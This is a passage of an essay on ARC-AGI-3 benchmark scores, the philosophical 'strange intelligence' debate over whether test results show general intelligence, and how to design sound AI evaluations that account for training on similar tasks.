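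By November 2026, models from several companies had completed or nearly completed the test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The list doesn't name the harness, but it gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95 per cent, so these scores should be compared with Astra's 99.9 rather than its 62.7.

Further down the list, some models show how far apart the old puzzles and the new games can be.

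| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |

Inkling 2 Small is the best of these models on the two older sets of grid puzzles and the worst on the games. A small model that had practised many grid puzzles would produce this pattern. But the games also require exploration and a longer memory, and the squared score heavily penalises clumsy play, so the results don't prove that its skill at the older puzzles comes only from practising similar ones.

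### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. After Astra's result, the foundation called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but didn't change that position. The games all have the same format, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. Work outside a game often has none of these features. A scientist, for example, may have to decide which question is worth studying.

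The foundation openly plans a new test whenever AI passes the old one, so a critic might accuse it of changing the standard for success. But it announced this test's limit in advance, and the limit follows from the foundation's definition, because 135 games are a very small sample of the skills people can acquire.

The foundation was less careful in interpreting the low scores in March. It argued that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of a domain, whereas human reasoning is "not bound by domain knowledge". But people also reason better about what they know. ESPN's basketball experts, for example, did much worse when the same problem was about marbles. People and machines differed only in degree, and on these games the difference disappeared within six months.

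### Strange intelligence

A score near 100 per cent may not establish general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a score near zero doesn't rule it out either. They reject the idea that all minds fit on one scale, with narrow AI at the bottom, human-level AI in the middle and superintelligence at the top.

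One definition of intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. On this view, intelligence is more general if it covers a wider range of goals and environments, but any single score for it is arbitrary because there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, since its weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

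Some researchers call human intelligence "familiar" because we are used to its pattern of strengths and weaknesses. AI systems have a different structure and history, so we should expect "strange intelligence" from them, which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that normally recognises such pictures gets it badly wrong. Critics take these failures as proof that the program never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They also cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs responded consistently to real features of the images that people can't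 see.

The argument also applies to success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes them generally intelligent. At best, such tests are informative about people because people who are good at puzzles tend to have other abilities too. The same abilities may not go together in a machine. A person who could explain a difficult proof could almost certainly count the letters in a word, but early chatbots could sometimes explain the proof and still miscount the letters.

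One test isn't enough to judge an AI system's general intelligence, and the history of ARC-AGI-3 supports this on both sides. But the suggestion that mental skills correlate poorly in people too goes too far. It relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner, and a century of test results is evidence against it. Benchmark scores also correlate strongly across language models, so a score on one benchmark helps predict scores on others, though it is less useful for predicting performance on tasks that no developer has prepared for.

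Chilson and Schwitzgebel's defence of odd mistakes also covers only isolated ones. A system that fails at easy tasks throughout a domain has a gap in its abilities, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of generality would show. The altered photograph, like the poisoned meat that a hunter leaves for a tiger, exploits a weakness. Anyone who finds such a weakness can use it repeatedly unless the system learns from the first few failures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that success needn't come on the first try, so a tester who finds a strange mistake should explain it to the system, or give it feedback, and see how soon the mistakes stop.

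### What a sound test needs

A sound test must use tasks that the model did not see in training. Even if the tasks are kept secret, a developer who knows their format can generate similar ones to train on, so it is best to invent the tasks, and preferably the format, after training ends.

Testers also need to count the data and help a system receives. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves within a game, and ARC Prize publishes the cost and the harness. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 for each one they finished. The number of similar games Astra had practised on matters more than the price, but nobody outside OpenAI knows it.

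Finally, testers need to compare the system's score with a novice's. Ordinary people are useful for this, but they too bring decades of experience that no one can count. A copy of the same model without the relevant training is closer to a true novice, because the two copies differ only in the training whose effect the tester wants to measure.

Suppose testers wait until a model is finished and then invent the tariff code of an imaginary country. They give the model and fifty new clerks the same manual, let them keep the same notes and correct every form. The median clerk needs 300 forms to reach the required standard, and the model needs 40. However, the developer may have trained the model on a million forms from real customs offices. To measure how much that practice helped, the testers give the same test to a second copy trained without those forms. If the second copy needs 45 forms,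 the practice explains little of the model's speed, but if it needs 280, the practice explains nearly all of it.

Training a second copy of a leading model from scratch would cost far too much for most tests. A developer could instead omit the customs forms from only the last stage of training, or run the whole comparison on a smaller model, as Aryabumi and colleagues did with computer code.
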